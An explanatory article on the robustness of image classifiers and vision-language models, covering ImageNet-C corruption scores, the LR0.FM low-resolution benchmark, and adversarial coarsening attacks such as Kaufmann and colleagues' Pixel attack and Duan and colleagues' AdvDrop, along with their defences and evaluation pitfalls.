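Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides objects more than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. Let *E* be the share of images that a classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

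$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Suppose a classifier's error rates on pixelated images at the five severities add up to 200 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 350. The classifier's corruption error for pixelation is then 200/350, or 57 percent. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these corruption errors over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet's mCE is 100 percent by definition, and a lower mCE is better.

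A classifier can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on every image, altered or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

ResNet-50 had a better mCE than AlexNet, at 76.7 percent, but its mean relative score was 105.0 percent, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy to the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE and that robustness itself had barely changed.

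The pixelate scores from 2019 show that higher clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness to pixelation. VGG-19, a network from 2014, misclassified 27.6 percent of clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5 percent, but its corruption error for pixelation was 102, meaning it made slightly more mistakes than AlexNet on pixelated images. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, lowered that score to 85. ResNet-50 scored 77. Researchers later found ways to train ResNet-50 that made it more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its best mCE on the leaderboard reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, which stops in 2022, is 53.6 percent, with a clean error of 24.2 percent compared with the original 23.9 percent.

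### How current models score

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image model with about 7 billion parameters, compares it with other leading image models on ImageNet-C. Each model stayed frozen, and only a final layer that turns its output into ImageNet labels was trained. The two older networks in this table come from the 2019 paper:

| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
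| AlexNet | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |

The five newer models are within two points of each other on clean images, but their mCE ranges from 19.6 to 33.0 percent. DINOv3 makes 27 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and, by mCE, about 20 percent as many on corrupted ones. For ResNet-50 the figures were 55 and 77 percent, so its advantage over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images. By this comparison, higher clean accuracy does not fully explain the gains of the best recent models. But pixelation is only one of the 15 corruptions in the average, so a model with a low mCE could still do poorly on pixelated images.

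*Tempora* (2026) studies test-time adaptation, in which a classifier keeps adjusting to the test images without seeing their labels, and reports accuracy separately for each corruption. In three sets of results, accuracy was 66.6 to 67.7 percent on pixelated images and 67.3 to 68.8 percent on JPEG-compressed images, but below 50 percent with defocus blur and below 39 percent with frosted-glass blur. Pixelation was therefore one of the milder ways to remove detail in these results. A classifier that adapts to pixelated images has an easier task than one that does not.

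Fixed resizing also hurts models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measures this on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult university-level questions with pictures, and lists the five most harmful corruptions for each model at three strengths. At medium strength, its "upsample" corruption lowered the accuracy of Gemma3-12B by 9.6 percentage points and that of InternVL3.5-8B by 8.0 points. "Downsample" was less harmful, lowering their accuracy by 5.9 and 4.6 points at high strength. Larger models were not obviously more robust. Upsampling at medium strength lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, by 12.0 points and that of the 4-billion-parameter version by 5.2. The larger model is not necessarily more fragile, though, because a model that answers more questions correctly has more points to lose.

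### LR0.FM and much smaller images

ImageNet-C stops at 56 pixels a side. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, went down to 16. They tested 66 versions of 10 families of image-text models, including CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. These models learn from millions or billions of pictures with captions, and they can sort images into categories that nobody trained them to recognise. This is zero-shot classification, and it works in four steps:

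1. For each category, software fills in phrases such as "a photo of a [label]".
2. The model's text half turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and averaging the lists gives one for the category.
3. The image half turns the picture into a list of the same length.
4. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the category with the highest total is the answer.

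The 80 phrases used for ImageNet include "a low resolution photo of a [label]", so the input to the text half contains a small hint that the picture may be of poor quality.

The 15 datasets include ImageNet and four variants of it: a newer collection of photographs, sketches, artistic versions, and photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies (ImageNet-A). The others include textures, scenes, 101 kinds of food, 37 breeds of pet, 100 types of aircraft, and satellite images of ten kinds of land use (EuroSAT). Pathak and colleagues shrank every image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side, then enlarged it to the size the model expects, using a bicubic filter both times. A 16 × 16 image has 256 pixels, one for every 196 in a 224 × 224 image.

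They give full results for a mid-sized EVA-CLIP model with 150 million parameters, averaged over the 15 datasets:

| Pixels per side | Accuracy (%) | Share of full-size accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (full size) | 69.6 | 100 |
| 128 | 68.8 | 99 |
| 64 | 65.2 | 94 |
| 32 | 53.5 | 77 |
| 16 | 28.1 | 40 |

Going from 224 pixels to 64 removes more than nine-tenths of the pixels and lowers accuracy by 4.4 points. Halving the size to 32 lowers it by another 11.7 points, and halving it again to 16 by another 25.4. Pathak and colleagues saw the same pattern across the models, with accuracy starting to decline at 64 × 64 and falling steeply below 32 × 32. ImageNet-C's strongest pixelation, at 56 pixels, is therefore close to the size at which serious losses begin on this benchmark.

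### Measuring robustness near chance

The usual way to compare models on such a test is relative robustness, the share of its full-size accuracy that a model keeps. With *A* for accuracy at full size and *A*ₙ for accuracy at *n* × *n* pixels, it is

$$\gamma_n = 1 - \frac{A - A_n}{A} = \frac{A_n}{A}$$

A model with poor accuracy at full size can still score well on relative robustness. One version of ALBEF, an older image-text model, identified 2.7 percent of the aircraft at full size and 1.0 percent at 16 pixels. Guessing gives 1 percent. Its relative robustness was 1.0/2.7, or 37 percent, one of the highest scores in the benchmark.

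Pathak and colleagues corrected this with a factor that shrinks to zero near chance. Let 𝓔 be the gap between full-size accuracy and the accuracy of guessing, which is 1/*C* for *C* categories. Their improved robustness is

$$\Gamma_n = \gamma_n \times \big(1 - e^{-200\,\mathcal{E}^2}\big)$$

For the ALBEF model, the gap is 0.017 and the factor is about 0.056, so its score falls from 37 to 2.1 percent. For a model 20 points above chance, the factor is almost 1 and the score barely changes. Models in between can still get misleadingly high scores. Another ALBEF version got 17.4 percent on the satellite images, where guessing gives 10 percent, and 17.3 percent when the images were only 16 pixels wide. Its relative robustness was 99 percent before the correction and 66 percent after it.

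They also changed how scores from different datasets combine. A plain average ranked the 66 models in almost the same order as ImageNet alone (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means identical order), but its ranking correlated only weakly with the one on satellite images (0.26). They therefore searched for weights that made the final ranking agree better with the datasets the plain average reflected poorly. These weights raised the correlation for satellite images to 0.49 and for ImageNet-A from 0.56 to 0.68, while lowering ImageNet's to 0.93.

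EuroSAT, ImageNet-A and the aircraft images together account for about 62 percent of the total weight, and food photographs for about 0.2 percent. Pathak and colleagues warn that the weighted score may not reflect true robustness and is better suited to comparing models, so they also report the plain average. The two scores can rank models differently. At 16 pixels, CLIP's larger transformer (428 million parameters) beat its mid-sized one (150 million) by 25.7 to 21.0 on the plain average but lost by 18.2 to 19.9 on the weighted score.

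### Which models held up best

Larger models were more robust on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same in 2019, when moving from a 50-layer to a 101-layer ResNeXt lowered the mCE from 68.2 to 62.2 percent. Most of the comparisons in LR0.FM are only correlations, because its 66 models differ in size, design, training data and training method at once. Comparisons within the CLIP family are cleaner, since all its versions learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs. At 32 pixels, CLIP's larger transformer kept 63.4 percent of its accuracy on the plain average, and the mid-sized one kept 53.0 percent. Design also mattered, as CLIP's largest ResNet, with 623 million parameters, kept only 44.2 percent. Transformers cut an image into square patches and relate every patch to every other, while ResNets slide small filters across it.

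Pathak and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the training data matters more than its quantity. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than several models trained on far fewer, and models trained on DataComp-1B generally beat models trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. The data-quality explanation is their weakest because they did not measure the quality of any dataset, which they name as a key limitation. They infer that DataComp-1B is the better dataset mainly because its models did better.

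They found that fine-tuned models, which had extra training on a narrower task, were less robust, because fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP did worse on the satellite and aircraft images. But these models' aircraft accuracies were all below 7 percent at full size, too low for differences in robustness to mean much. By the corrected measure, two fine-tuned versions of ALBEF did better on aircraft at 16 pixels than the version they started from, scoring 11.3 and 11.0 percent against its 4.2 percent.

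Models that take larger input images were also less robust. The larger CLIP transformer allows a direct comparison because it comes in versions for 224-pixel and 336-pixel images with the same number of parameters. At 32 pixels, the 224-pixel version kept 63.4 percent of its accuracy and the 336-pixel version kept 61.1 percent, a small difference. Pathak and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra stretching needed to enlarge a tiny image to 336 pixels.

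Many of the errors were near misses. At low resolution, EVA-CLIP confused bald eagles with vultures and balloons with bubbles. At 16 pixels its mistakes were cruder, such as mixing up oranges and bananas, but Pathak and colleagues still judged them reasonable. They picked these examples by hand and did not count how many errors were of this kind. As a rough check, on 16-pixel pet photographs the mid-sized EVA-CLIP model named the right breed 51.8 percent of the time and had it among its top five guesses 84.7 percent of the time. Five random guesses would include the right breed about 14 percent of the time, so the model had often narrowed the breed down even when its first guess was wrong.

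### Limits of a fixed test

The two benchmarks resize images differently. Pathak and colleagues call their images pixelated, but bicubic enlargement produces a smooth blur, with none of the flat squares of ImageNet-C. A score at 64 pixels on one benchmark therefore does not transfer to the other, even though the sizes are close. Small changes in preparation also affect scores. When Pathak and colleagues reordered their steps to suit other software, cropping the small image before enlarging it, the same EVA-CLIP model's accuracy at 16 pixels fell from 28.1 to 25.0 percent, a gap as large as many of the differences between models.

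The scores also do not distinguish errors caused by lost detail from errors caused by failing to use the detail that remains. At 16 pixels some pet breeds and aircraft types may be impossible to tell apart, and LR0.FM has no human scores for comparison. Pathak and colleagues found that the damage is greatest in the models' early layers, and a small add-on trained to compensate for it recovered a few points. *An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them* (Li and Jiao, 2025) instead trained networks on simplified pictures. On tiny photographs in ten categories, a small network that learned from versions redrawn with only 10 geometric shapes reached 60.0 percent, against 72.1 percent for one that learned from the originals. Much of the information about broad categories therefore survives drastic simplification, but this result does not establish how much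 survives for 1,000 categories or for breeds of dog.

Both benchmarks also coarsen every image in the same way, whatever the classifier. An optimised pixelation attack would move the grid, pixelate some regions more than others or pick the most damaging strength for each photograph. Accuracy could be much lower against such an attack, as with Engstrom and colleagues' rotations and shifts.

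## Attacks that choose where and how to coarsen an image

An attacker can search, within a limit on strength, for the coarsening that most disrupts a particular classifier on a particular photograph. Classifiers that handle random pixelation almost perfectly misclassify nearly every image when an attacker chooses the pixelation.

### Settings in place of pixels

Kaufmann and colleagues built all their attacks on one recipe. A function *A* takes a photograph *x* and a list of settings *d* and returns an altered image *A*(*x*, *d*). In a coarsening attack, the settings control how strongly each part of the picture loses detail. The budget ε limits a norm of *d*, so the attacker can produce any image in the set

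$$S(x) = \{A(x,d) : \|d\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Ordinary norm-bounded noise is the special case *A*(*x*, *d*) = *x* + *d*, where the settings are the pixel changes themselves. With any other function, ε does not directly limit the pixel changes, so a modest change of settings can change pixel values greatly.

The attacker finds good settings with PGD. Writing *x*′ for the altered image, the gradient for setting *k* is

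$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial d_k}$$

The factor ∂*L*/∂*x*′ᵢ is the gradient that ordinary PGD uses, and ∂*x*′ᵢ/∂*d*ₖ is the rate at which the value of pixel *i* changes with setting *k*. PGD then runs as it does on pixels, except that the budget limits the settings. This works only if *A* is differentiable, so that a slight change to a setting changes the image slightly and smoothly. The pixelate program in ImageNet-C is not differentiable because it shrinks a photograph to a whole number of pixels.

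Kaufmann's group gave the attacker full access to the network's parameters and ruled out defences that hide the gradient, because earlier research had shown that they fail. Most of the group's attacks take little longer to run than PGD on pixels.

An attack can also search over settings more abstract than a level of pixelation, such as the parameters of a neural network that redraws images. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) searched for parameters that made the redrawn picture hard to classify, then trained the classifier on the results. One of the networks they tried produced pictures that had lost fine detail, so this kind of search can coarsen an image without anyone programming it to.

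### The Pixel attack step by step

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark of attacks that a defender has not trained against. Its 2023 version added an attack called Pixel, which Kaufmann and colleagues modelled on the pixelate corruption. It works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into a grid of square blocks and compute each block's average colour.
2. Give every block its own level of pixelation, starting from random values.
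3. Pixelate each block to its level and pass the image to the classifier.
4. Compute how the loss would change if each block's level rose slightly.
5. Move the levels in the direction that raises the loss, and scale them down if their L2 norm exceeds the budget.
6. Repeat from step 3, for 100 steps in all.

The budget is 3, 5 or 10 for low, medium and high strength, and the headline results use 5. The paper describes the levels only in words. A natural way to make them differentiable is to blend each block with its average, much as the benchmark's separate Blur attack blends each pixel with a blurred copy. With *m*_B for the average of block *B* and *d*_B for its level,

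$$x'_i = (1-d_B)\,x_i + d_B\,m_B \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_B} = \sum_{i\in B}(m_B - x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}$$

The gradient for a block is large only if the block contains detail and the classifier's loss responds to that detail. A patch of clear sky has *x*ᵢ ≈ *m*_B throughout, so pixelating it has almost no effect. The high-contrast block of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has an average of 0.5. If the loss rises equally when any of the four pixels brightens, the sum is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, and the attack gains nothing from pixelating the block. If the loss gradients are 2, −1, 0 and −2, the sum is 1.3 and the block is a good target.

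Blending at any level leaves each block's average colour unchanged, so a classifier that used only those averages would be immune to the attack, whatever the budget. An attack of this form can succeed only by removing within-block detail that the classifier uses.

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) also works region by region, but it adds norm-bounded noise instead of coarsening the image. It divides a photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and flips noise of 4/255 up or down across a whole patch at a time. This shifts the patch's average and leaves the detail inside it almost intact.

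The meaning of a Pixel budget of 5 depends on the block size and the range of the levels, neither of which the paper gives. If a level of 1 means a completely averaged block, a budget of 5 allows 25 such blocks, because the square root of 25 is 5, or 100 half-averaged blocks. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it would pixelate every block to 36 percent if the blocks were 16 pixels wide, but to only 9 percent if they were 4 pixels wide. Under this reading, much of the photograph keeps its detail however the attacker distributes the budget.

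### Random levels and chosen levels

In a test on 1,000 images, a standard ResNet-50 classified 75.2 percent of the clean photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 74.1 percent when pixelation levels were set at random and 4.8 percent when the attack optimised them.

ResNet-50 scored even lower in the benchmark's main results, at 0.3 percent. Chance cannot explain the difference, since a network with a true accuracy of 0.3 percent would get about 3 of 1,000 images right, and ResNet-50 got 48 right in the smaller test. Its average accuracy over the benchmark's eight main attacks was also much higher there, at 13.2 percent against 1.6. Kaufmann and colleagues probably ran the smaller test with weaker settings, though they do not say so. Either way, the comparison between random and chosen levels holds within the smaller test, which used the same network for both.

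One would expect such a wide gap when an attack has many settings. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of the gradient *g* and the levels *d*. Levels that point along the gradient raise the loss by ε‖*g*‖. With *N* blocks, levels that point in a random direction typically change it by only ε‖*g*‖/√*N*, which is 1/14 as much for 196 blocks and 1/56 as much for 3,136. Trying many random directions helps little, because the best of 1,000 has only about three times the effect of a typical one.

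Kaufmann's group found that accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks, was about 74 percent when a random search had 1,000 tries per image to choose the settings, compared with 7.2 percent when PGD chose them. Engstrom's group could use a simple grid of rotations and shifts because their attack had only three settings, an angle and two distances.

A chosen change can also look milder than a random one. In the 2019 version of the benchmark, before Pixel existed, Kang, Sun and colleagues included an attack that draws snowflakes over a photograph. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones but did more damage.

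Training that makes a classifier more robust to random image changes may barely help when an attacker chooses the changes. DeepAugment trains a classifier on pictures that a randomly altered neural network has redrawn. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 61.1 percent. It raised average accuracy from 55.2 to 60.2 percent under random versions of their attacks, but only from 1.6 to 3.0 percent under optimised versions. A good score on a fixed coarsening benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a classifier could withstand an attacker who chooses the coarsening.

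### Whether people can still name the pictures

People could still recognise most photographs altered by the Pixel attack, which cut classifier accuracy from 75 percent to almost zero. Kaufmann and colleagues paid online workers to label images from 200 ImageNet categories in a multiple-choice format, with four people judging each image. The majority answer was correct for 95.4 percent of the clean photographs and 92.6 percent of the altered ones.

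Workers could also mark an image as "corrupted or ambiguous" instead of labeling it, though the instructions asked them to avoid this unless necessary. They marked 1.8 percent of the pixelated images this way and 4.2 percent of the clean ones. Pixelated images should be harder to label, so this result suggests that differences of two or three percentage points in this study are partly noise.

The workers had an easier task than the classifier. They knew from their instructions that one of the labels offered was correct, while ResNet-50 chose among all 1,000 categories, including the many breeds of dog. The workers spent about four seconds on each image, so the study measures quick recognition. Still, the easier task is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points. The workers scored only 2.8 points lower on pixelated images than on clean ones, so most of the pixelated images were clearly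 still recognizable.

### Attacks carried over to another classifier

Outside a laboratory, an attacker may not have access to the classifier's parameters. Attackers often work around this by building the attack on a different network and hoping that the altered images also fool the target, an effect called transfer. Kaufmann and colleagues tested transfer with 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for three ordinarily trained networks: ResNet-50, a small vision transformer (ViT-small) and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a more recent network that slides filters across the image as ResNets do.

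| Pixel attack built on | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.2 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Random levels | 74.1 | 77.3 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 62.8 | 73.6 |
| ViT-small | 53.3 | 2.1 | 70.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 51.7 | 57.2 | 6.0 |

Each network's accuracy collapses when the attacker can use that network's gradient. An attack built on ResNet-50 lowers ViT-small's accuracy by 15.7 points from its clean level, to 62.8 percent. This drop is much smaller than under a direct attack but far larger than the 1.2 points lost with random levels. Attacks built on other networks lower accuracy most for ResNet-50 and least for ConvNeXt-V2-tiny.

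Pixelation chosen by the attack transferred between networks better than ordinary adversarial noise in this test. PGD noise built on ResNet-50 lowered ViT-small's accuracy by 5.4 points, about a third of the loss from pixelation. When ResNet-50 was the target, images built on ConvNeXt-V2-tiny lowered its accuracy by 23.5 points with pixelation and 7.4 points with noise. One explanation is that networks of different designs depend on some of the same local detail, so removing it hurts all of them, whereas noise exploits weaknesses specific to one network. However, the limits on pixelation and noise are in different units, so the comparison may also reflect how strong each attack was. If the test did use weaker settings than the main results, stronger pixelation would probably transfer even better.

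### AdvDrop and learned rounding

The Pixel attack lets the attacker choose where in an image to remove detail. In AdvDrop, an attack by Duan and colleagues, the attacker instead adjusts JPEG's table of rounding steps to choose which wave patterns lose detail.

AdvDrop begins much as JPEG compression does. In each 8 × 8 patch, it centres the pixel values on zero and computes the strengths of the 64 wave patterns, numbered by *u* and *v* from 0 to 7:

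$$c_{uv} = \tfrac14\, C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{k=0}^{7}\sum_{m=0}^{7} x_{km}\cos\frac{(2k+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2m+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *C*(0) is 1/√2 and every other *C* is 1. Larger values of *u* and *v* correspond to finer waves. The transform itself loses nothing, since running it backwards returns the patch. Only the rounding removes detail, and each wave has its own rounding step *q*.

Every step in the quantization table starts at 1, which hardly alters the picture. AdvDrop then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each step and moves the step up or down by 1, which keeps the table in whole numbers. The budget is the furthest any step may move from its starting value, and Duan's group tried budgets of 20, 60 and 100.

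Rounding is a poor fit for gradients. As a function of its input, it is a staircase, flat except for sudden jumps. Detail vanishes at the jumps, and the gradient gives no warning of them. AdvDrop therefore replaces the staircase with a smooth curve, adapted from research on compressing neural networks, which becomes steeper as the attack proceeds. Write *c*/*q* as a whole number *n* plus a fraction *u* (no longer the wave's number). In a form that runs exactly from 0 to 1 as the fraction does, the smoothed strength is *q*(*n* + φ(*u*)) with

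$$\varphi(u) = \frac12\left[1 + \frac{\tanh\big(s\,(u-\tfrac12)\big)}{\tanh(s/2)}\right], \qquad s = \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

True rounding turns a fraction of 0.6 into 1. The curve turns it into 0.61 when α is 0.5, 0.74 when α is 0.01 and 0.88 when α is 0.0001. AdvDrop lowers α steadily, so the curve has useful gradients at the start and is close to true rounding by the end.

Duan and colleagues ran the attack against a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and it worked on nearly every one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

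| Budget on the rounding steps | Targeted success (%) | Untargeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| 60 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Targeted attacks were slower, running for up to 500 steps compared with 50 for untargeted ones. They needed 496 steps on average to pass a 99 percent success rate with a budget of 20, but only 61 with a budget of 100.

At the largest budget, AdvDrop's altered files were 36 percent smaller on average than the originals, whereas PGD noise made files larger. This is a sign that AdvDrop removes information, although its rounding can also strengthen a wave.

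### Which waves matter

In one of the AdvDrop paper's ablation tests, Duan and colleagues deleted a whole frequency band from each photograph, without running the attack, and measured ResNet-50's accuracy, which was 100 percent beforehand by construction. Accuracy fell to 30.0 percent without the low frequencies, 84.4 percent without the middle band, and 86.5 percent without the high band.

The network therefore depended most on broad shapes and colours, and removing all the finest waves lowered its accuracy by only 13.5 points. Yet AdvDrop, which mostly removed high-frequency detail, fooled it almost every time. Selective removal did far more harm than uniform removal, much as chosen pixelation does more harm than random pixelation. The comparison is imperfect because AdvDrop can also round low-frequency waves, and a little damage there may contribute a lot.

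Duan's group also examined where AdvDrop removed detail in a few pictures. In a photograph of a penguin, the network relied mainly on the head, but AdvDrop removed the most detail from the richly textured body. These examples are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with how pixelation works, since a coarsening attack cannot change a flat region by pixelating it.

Other attacks alter the frequencies of the whole image. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that use gradients to change each wave's strength, its position (phase), or both. These attacks can strengthen fine waves as well as weaken them, and only weakening them coarsens the image.

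### How well defences and appearances hold up

Some defences clean an image before the classifier sees it, for example by compressing it, to remove the attacker's noise. With AdvDrop, there may be little noise for them to remove, and they cannot restore missing detail. Duan and colleagues tested four such defences: a median filter, a reduction in the number of colours, JPEG compression at quality 30, and pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours. AdvDrop's images still fooled the network 80 to 96 percent of the time, and under each defence they fooled it more often than images from any of the other attacks. The network classified no more than 30 percent of AdvDrop's images correctly at any JPEG quality.

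The comparison somewhat favours AdvDrop, because Duan's group gave it their largest budget, 100, while the rival attacks had the small budgets usual for noise. A stronger noise attack might have survived cleaning better.

Adversarial training was the best defence in the experiment, with 44.5 percent of AdvDrop's images fooling the adversarially trained network. But this was a transfer test, in which Duan's group saved computation by making the images on another network. An attack on the adversarially trained network itself would probably do better. Six other attacks scored between 41.6 and 43.0 percent in the same test, a narrow range for such different methods. Much of that error may be mistakes the network also makes on clean photographs, which the comparison does not separate out.

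Independent measurements partly support the claim that AdvDrop's changes are hard to see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared several targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. AdvDrop scored 0.064 and PGD 0.216 on LPIPS, the neural-network measure of visible difference, where lower means closer to the original. However, AdvDrop's largest pixel change was 0.07, about twice the usual norm bound of 8/255.

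AdvDrop did much worse on 32 × 32 images. The largest pixel change was 0.46 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. The LPIPS score on CIFAR-10 was 0.448, compared with 0.086 for PGD. An 8 × 8 patch covers a sixteenth of an image this size, so coarse rounding inside it can obscure a large part of the object.

Chen and colleagues also object that dividing the image into patches leaves visible marks, and that AdvDrop has limited success with targeted attacks. Their own results only partly support the second objection. AdvDrop succeeded on 100 percent of the ImageNet photographs, 97.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and 90.7 percent of the CIFAR-100 images. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which removes some information and adds some from another image.

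### Why the remaining accuracy may be too high

When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the search may have been poor. Kaufmann and colleagues found a clear case of a poor search when they tested the large version of DINOv2. It kept 15.3 percent accuracy under PGD noise with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, while most other networks without adversarial training score zero. They then ran two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, both versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One of the two aims at specific wrong labels. The accuracy of DINOv2 fell to 0.0 percent.

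| L-infinity budget | DINOv2 ViT-large, PGD (%) | DINOv2 ViT-large, stronger attacks (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, stronger attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| 8/255 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 |

Making PGD's budget four times larger lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only 2.3 points, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 22.9. If a larger budget barely helps an attacker, the search is probably stuck. The stronger attacks changed the ResNet-50's scores by only 3 to 6 points, so a weak search can overstate some networks' robustness more than others' and distort a ranking.

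These tests used noise on pixels, but the Pixel attack relies on the same PGD search. DINOv2 ViT-large also had the highest Pixel score in the benchmark's main table, 17.2 percent, and Kaufmann's group did not repeat that test with a stronger search. Some or all of the 17.2 percent may come from PGD failing to find damaging levels, so the score is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst pixelation within the budget. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.3 percent, so a better attack could barely lower its score.

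The method does not require PGD. For a fixed *x*, the classifier's output on *A*(*x*, *d*) depends only on the settings *d*, so a researcher could instead search the pixelation levels with Auto-PGD or gradient-free methods.

An attack's success can depend heavily on its search method, even when the transformation and budget stay the same. Against ResNet-50, AdvDrop succeeded 5.0 percent of the time with ordinary rounding, 65.2 percent with an earlier smooth approximation of rounding, and 97.2 percent with the curve that Duan and colleagues finally used. Testing with only ordinary rounding would have made the network look far more robust than it was.

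## Rotations, warps and other transformations outside the norm bound

The four broad kinds of transformation outside the norm bound coarsen an image, move its pixels, recolour them or cover them up. Researchers limit the strength of each kind differently, and which search method finds the most damaging version depends largely on how many settings the transformation has.

### Four kinds of change

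| Kind | Examples | Usual limit on strength |
|---|---|---|
| Move pixels | Rotating, sliding or stretching the image, elastic warps, sliding blocks | Largest angle or distance, or a norm of the movements |
| Recolour pixels | Changes of brightness, contrast or hue | Distance between the colour formula and one that changes nothing |
| Cover pixels | Snow, fog, polygons, bars | Brightness, size or density of the overlay |
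| Remove detail | Pixelation, blur, erasing texture | Level of coarsening, for the whole image or for each part |

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues that includes the Pixel attack, also includes other attacks. Elastic replaces each pixel with the colour from a nearby point, and smooths these shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. Klotski cuts the image into blocks and slides each one. HSV changes hue, saturation and brightness. Snow adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes, and Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture. Texture blackens the edges of objects and whitens everything else, which leaves a silhouette. The JPEG attack adds calculated changes to the frequency coefficients that JPEG files store, so it works more like norm-bounded noise than like compression.

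Limiting a transformation's parameters can be as crude as limiting pixel changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes rotating, sliding, cropping and scaling with six numbers, and limits a norm of their difference from the six numbers that leave the image unchanged. With coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, a 30-degree rotation has an L2 distance of 0.73 from no change, the same as scaling the picture by 52 percent or sliding it by 37 percent of its width. A limit that allows the rotation therefore also allows changes that would hide much of the object.

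Recolouring has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, multiply each pixel's red, green and blue values by a 3 × 3 matrix and add a constant to each. They limit either how far these 12 numbers are from the values that leave the image unchanged, or the loss of structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares small windows of the two images. They can also use different numbers for each region of the image. Smaller regions bring the attack closer to ordinary norm-bounded pixel noise, which it becomes when every region is a single pixel.

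Researchers vary in how carefully they check that altered images still match their labels. Engstrom and colleagues relied on their own judgement to keep rotations and shifts small enough that the images looked similar to the originals. Kaufmann's paid workers correctly named 91.2 percent of the images altered by the eight main attacks, against 95.4 percent of the clean ones. They did worst on Glitch, which greys the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars, naming 80.2 percent correctly and marking 16 percent as corrupted or ambiguous. A classifier's errors on Glitch are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than its errors on Elastic, where workers named 92.0 percent correctly.

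### Rotations and shifts on three datasets

Engstrom's group turned each test image about its centre by up to 30 degrees, then slid it by up to about a tenth of its width in each direction. A pixel at (*u*, *v*), measured from the centre, moves to

$$u_{\text{new}} = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + a \qquad\qquad v_{\text{new}} = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + b$$

The attacker chooses only the angle θ and the two distances *a* and *b*. Engstrom's group compared four ways of choosing them: one random choice, the worst of ten random choices, 200 steps of PGD from a random start, and a grid search over all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 values each of *a* and *b*. They tested networks with ordinary training on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet, where the network was a ResNet-50.

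| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random choice | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of ten random choices | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

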